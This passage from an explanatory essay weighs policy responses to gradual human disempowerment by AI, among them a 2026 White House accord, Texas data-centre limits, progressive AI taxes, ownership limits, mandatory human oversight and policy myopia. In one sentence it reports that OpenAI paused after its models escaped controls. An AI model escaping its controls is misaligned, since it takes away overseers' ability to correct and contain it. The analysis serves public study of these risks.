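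The third attempt was a one-page White House accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Five days after the signing, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but it is also meant to keep the United States in the lead.

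At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The accord was therefore still in effect after two months, but its success will depend on whether the auditors find problems and the companies act on them. Its commitments concern dangerous capabilities and unauthorized access to computer systems, and do not limit how much electricity, land or work AI takes up.

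None of these measures returned resources that AI was already using. Texas stopped new data centres from connecting, but those already connected kept their electricity. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it gave up any chips or power while it paused. If every company in the world had done the same, AI's share of resources would at most have stopped growing.

A permanent pause would hold AI's share constant, as in the constant-share test. It would prevent the losses that depend on further growth, like the fall in horse numbers after 1920, but a committed loss would still happen. In the example of bidding for a fixed supply, freezing AI spending at 400 would leave people with 20 units out of 100. For people to get back to 50 units, AI spending would have to fall by three-quarters, and for them to get back to 80, it would have to fall by 94%.

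The amount of habitat that must be returned can also be small. In the model of occupied sites, a population is doomed if destruction stops with 21% of its habitat gone, but returning two percentage points early enough would save it. Nobody would know where the threshold was, though, and whoever held that habitat would want to keep it.

Taking back resources is usually harder than refusing them at the permit stage, because a company that has to close a finished data centre loses the building, its customers and perhaps its ability to repay its loans. In November, staff of the Texas utility commission drafted a standard contract for large users that would let ERCOT reallocate their transmission capacity in specified circumstances. If regulators adopt it, later governments would have a legal way to move capacity, though it might go to another data centre.

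### Taxes, ownership limits and human oversight

Kulveit and colleagues propose that governments limit AI's influence directly by taxing AI revenue progressively, restricting AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. The tax does the most to return a share of that revenue to people.

In the bidding example, suppose a tax takes part of the AI buyers' budget and gives it to people, who spend it all on the same scarce resource. The tax changes how the units are divided, but total spending and the price stay the same. The table shows how many of the 100 units people get.

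| AI buyers' spending before tax | People's units, no tax | People's units, 25% tax | People's units, 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 1,600 | 6 | 29 | 53 |
| 25,600 | less than 1 | 25 | 50 |

People's share never drops below the tax rate, however large AI spending becomes, so a government would have to base the rate on the share of scarce resources it wanted people to keep. A 2% tax on a vastly larger economy might pay for plenty of manufactured goods, but it would guarantee people only about 2% of the land if land went to the highest bidder. The guaranteed minimum share also disappears if companies can move their profits to a country without the tax.

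Kulveit and colleagues suggest using some of the revenue to subsidize human participation in key sectors. Such a subsidy could preserve skills better than an equal cash payment, because it would keep people practising them. It would resemble adding populations to delay the deadline.

Limits on AI ownership would be easiest to impose before AI agents own much. A law could then stop money from leaking to agents, as Millidge fears it will, without taking anything away. Later, the same law would mean confiscating property that businesses depended on. Such a law could also be easy to evade. A person might own a company on paper and sign whatever its AI agent decided, so the law would have to define control as well as ownership.

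Mandatory oversight would help with reversal mainly by ensuring that people still know how to make the decisions if they need to take them back, though it returns no land or energy. This requires paying for overseers who have the time and authority to reject what an AI proposes.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that limits of this kind would last. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries that adopted strict limits might also fall behind others, until the strongest economies were in countries where people had the least influence. They therefore expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps", but say these could be steps towards something more robust.

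A stopgap, such as a tax that delayed the deadline by ten years, could be decisive if countries used the time to agree on common rules, but of little use otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues hope for international coordination and for research on how whole societies of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. But they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

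Using one institution to correct another can create a new problem, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. For example, public payments can leave people dependent on the state. Similarly, if governments regulated AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, they would gain power over how citizens understand the world. If citizens instead got more direct control over the government, public decisions would be more exposed to manipulated opinion.

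Alaska shows both the benefit and the risk of state payments. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Residents could still vote and had jobs. People who lived entirely on such a dividend would have been hurt much more and might have had less power to object.

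Shifted burdens are a reason to spread protection across several institutions, not to reject state action. A family with some wages, some shares and a public payment is safer than one that gets the same total from the payment alone. Protection also depends on who can change the rules. A dividend that a government can halve in one budget protects less than one that only a large majority can reduce.

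### Policy myopia

Sahoo gives a reason why governments might not use the time a stopgap provides, which is policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower structural risks. He argues that future AI systems would strengthen this tendency by selecting and amplifying whatever holds people's attention, so a sudden wave of layoffs would draw attention away from a gradual loss of economic influence, even if officials knew the gradual loss was worse.

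He then describes how this could destroy a government's ability to recover. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and takes analysts away from long-term work. An economist who studies slow risks is interrupted so often that she leaves. Eventually no one in the government can recognize the problem or design a response, and rebuilding that expertise would compete with the next crisis for money. Public registers that let citizens challenge AI decisions would not help much by then, because they also need expert staff.

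In Sahoo's simulation, the safeguards postpone people's loss of influence by only about ten years. But his claim that recovery becomes infeasible depends on his assumption that institutions will keep choosing short-term efficiency. Governments sometimes protect long-term work from daily politics, for example by letting central banks set interest rates independently.

Sahoo's own remedies extend that idea. Constitutions could protect budgets for prevention so that only a large majority could change them. Some major decisions would stay with people, even where AI could decide faster, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. Limits on corporate political speech and on the movement of capital would make it harder to turn economic power into political power. Sahoo accepts that these measures waste resources, but he considers the waste justified to keep people able to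 govern.

The events of 2026 fit his account in one respect. OpenAI stopped after its models had escaped controls, and Texas acted after months of public opposition to particular projects. No government or company paused AI in response to a decline in people's long-run share of resources. But three cases from one country in one year are weak evidence, and no such decline is yet clear enough for a government to have ignored it.

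### Acting on a forecast

Unlike a species in extinction debt, people can act on a forecast. Texas, for example, held back data centres before they were built, partly because of how they might affect the grid.

An older example is the agreement to protect the ozone layer, under which governments began in 1987 to restrict the chemicals destroying it, when most of the predicted skin cancers still lay in the future. Because those chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades, some harm was already committed, and scientists expect the layer to need much of this century to recover fully. But governments had observed damage as well as a forecast to act on, since scientists had reported an ozone hole over Antarctica two years earlier. Few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. AI has many more producers and users, and there may be no substitute that offers the same profits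 without the same competition for resources.

Forecasts about AI are also less certain. Chemists could test in a laboratory how chlorine destroys ozone, whereas forecasts of living standards under AI come only from models. If governments acted early and the decline never came, critics could reasonably say that it would not have come anyway. Kulveit and colleagues recommend better forecasting tools, including conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. These could help people compare remedies before trying them, although traders have little reason to bet in a market that takes thirty years to settle.

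A forecast is useful only while people can still act on it. Kulveit and colleagues believe intervention is possible now. The events in Texas and at OpenAI support this only for short pauses by authorities that already control a grid or a training run. People have not yet needed to take back a large share of resources from AI, so there is no comparable case of them doing so.
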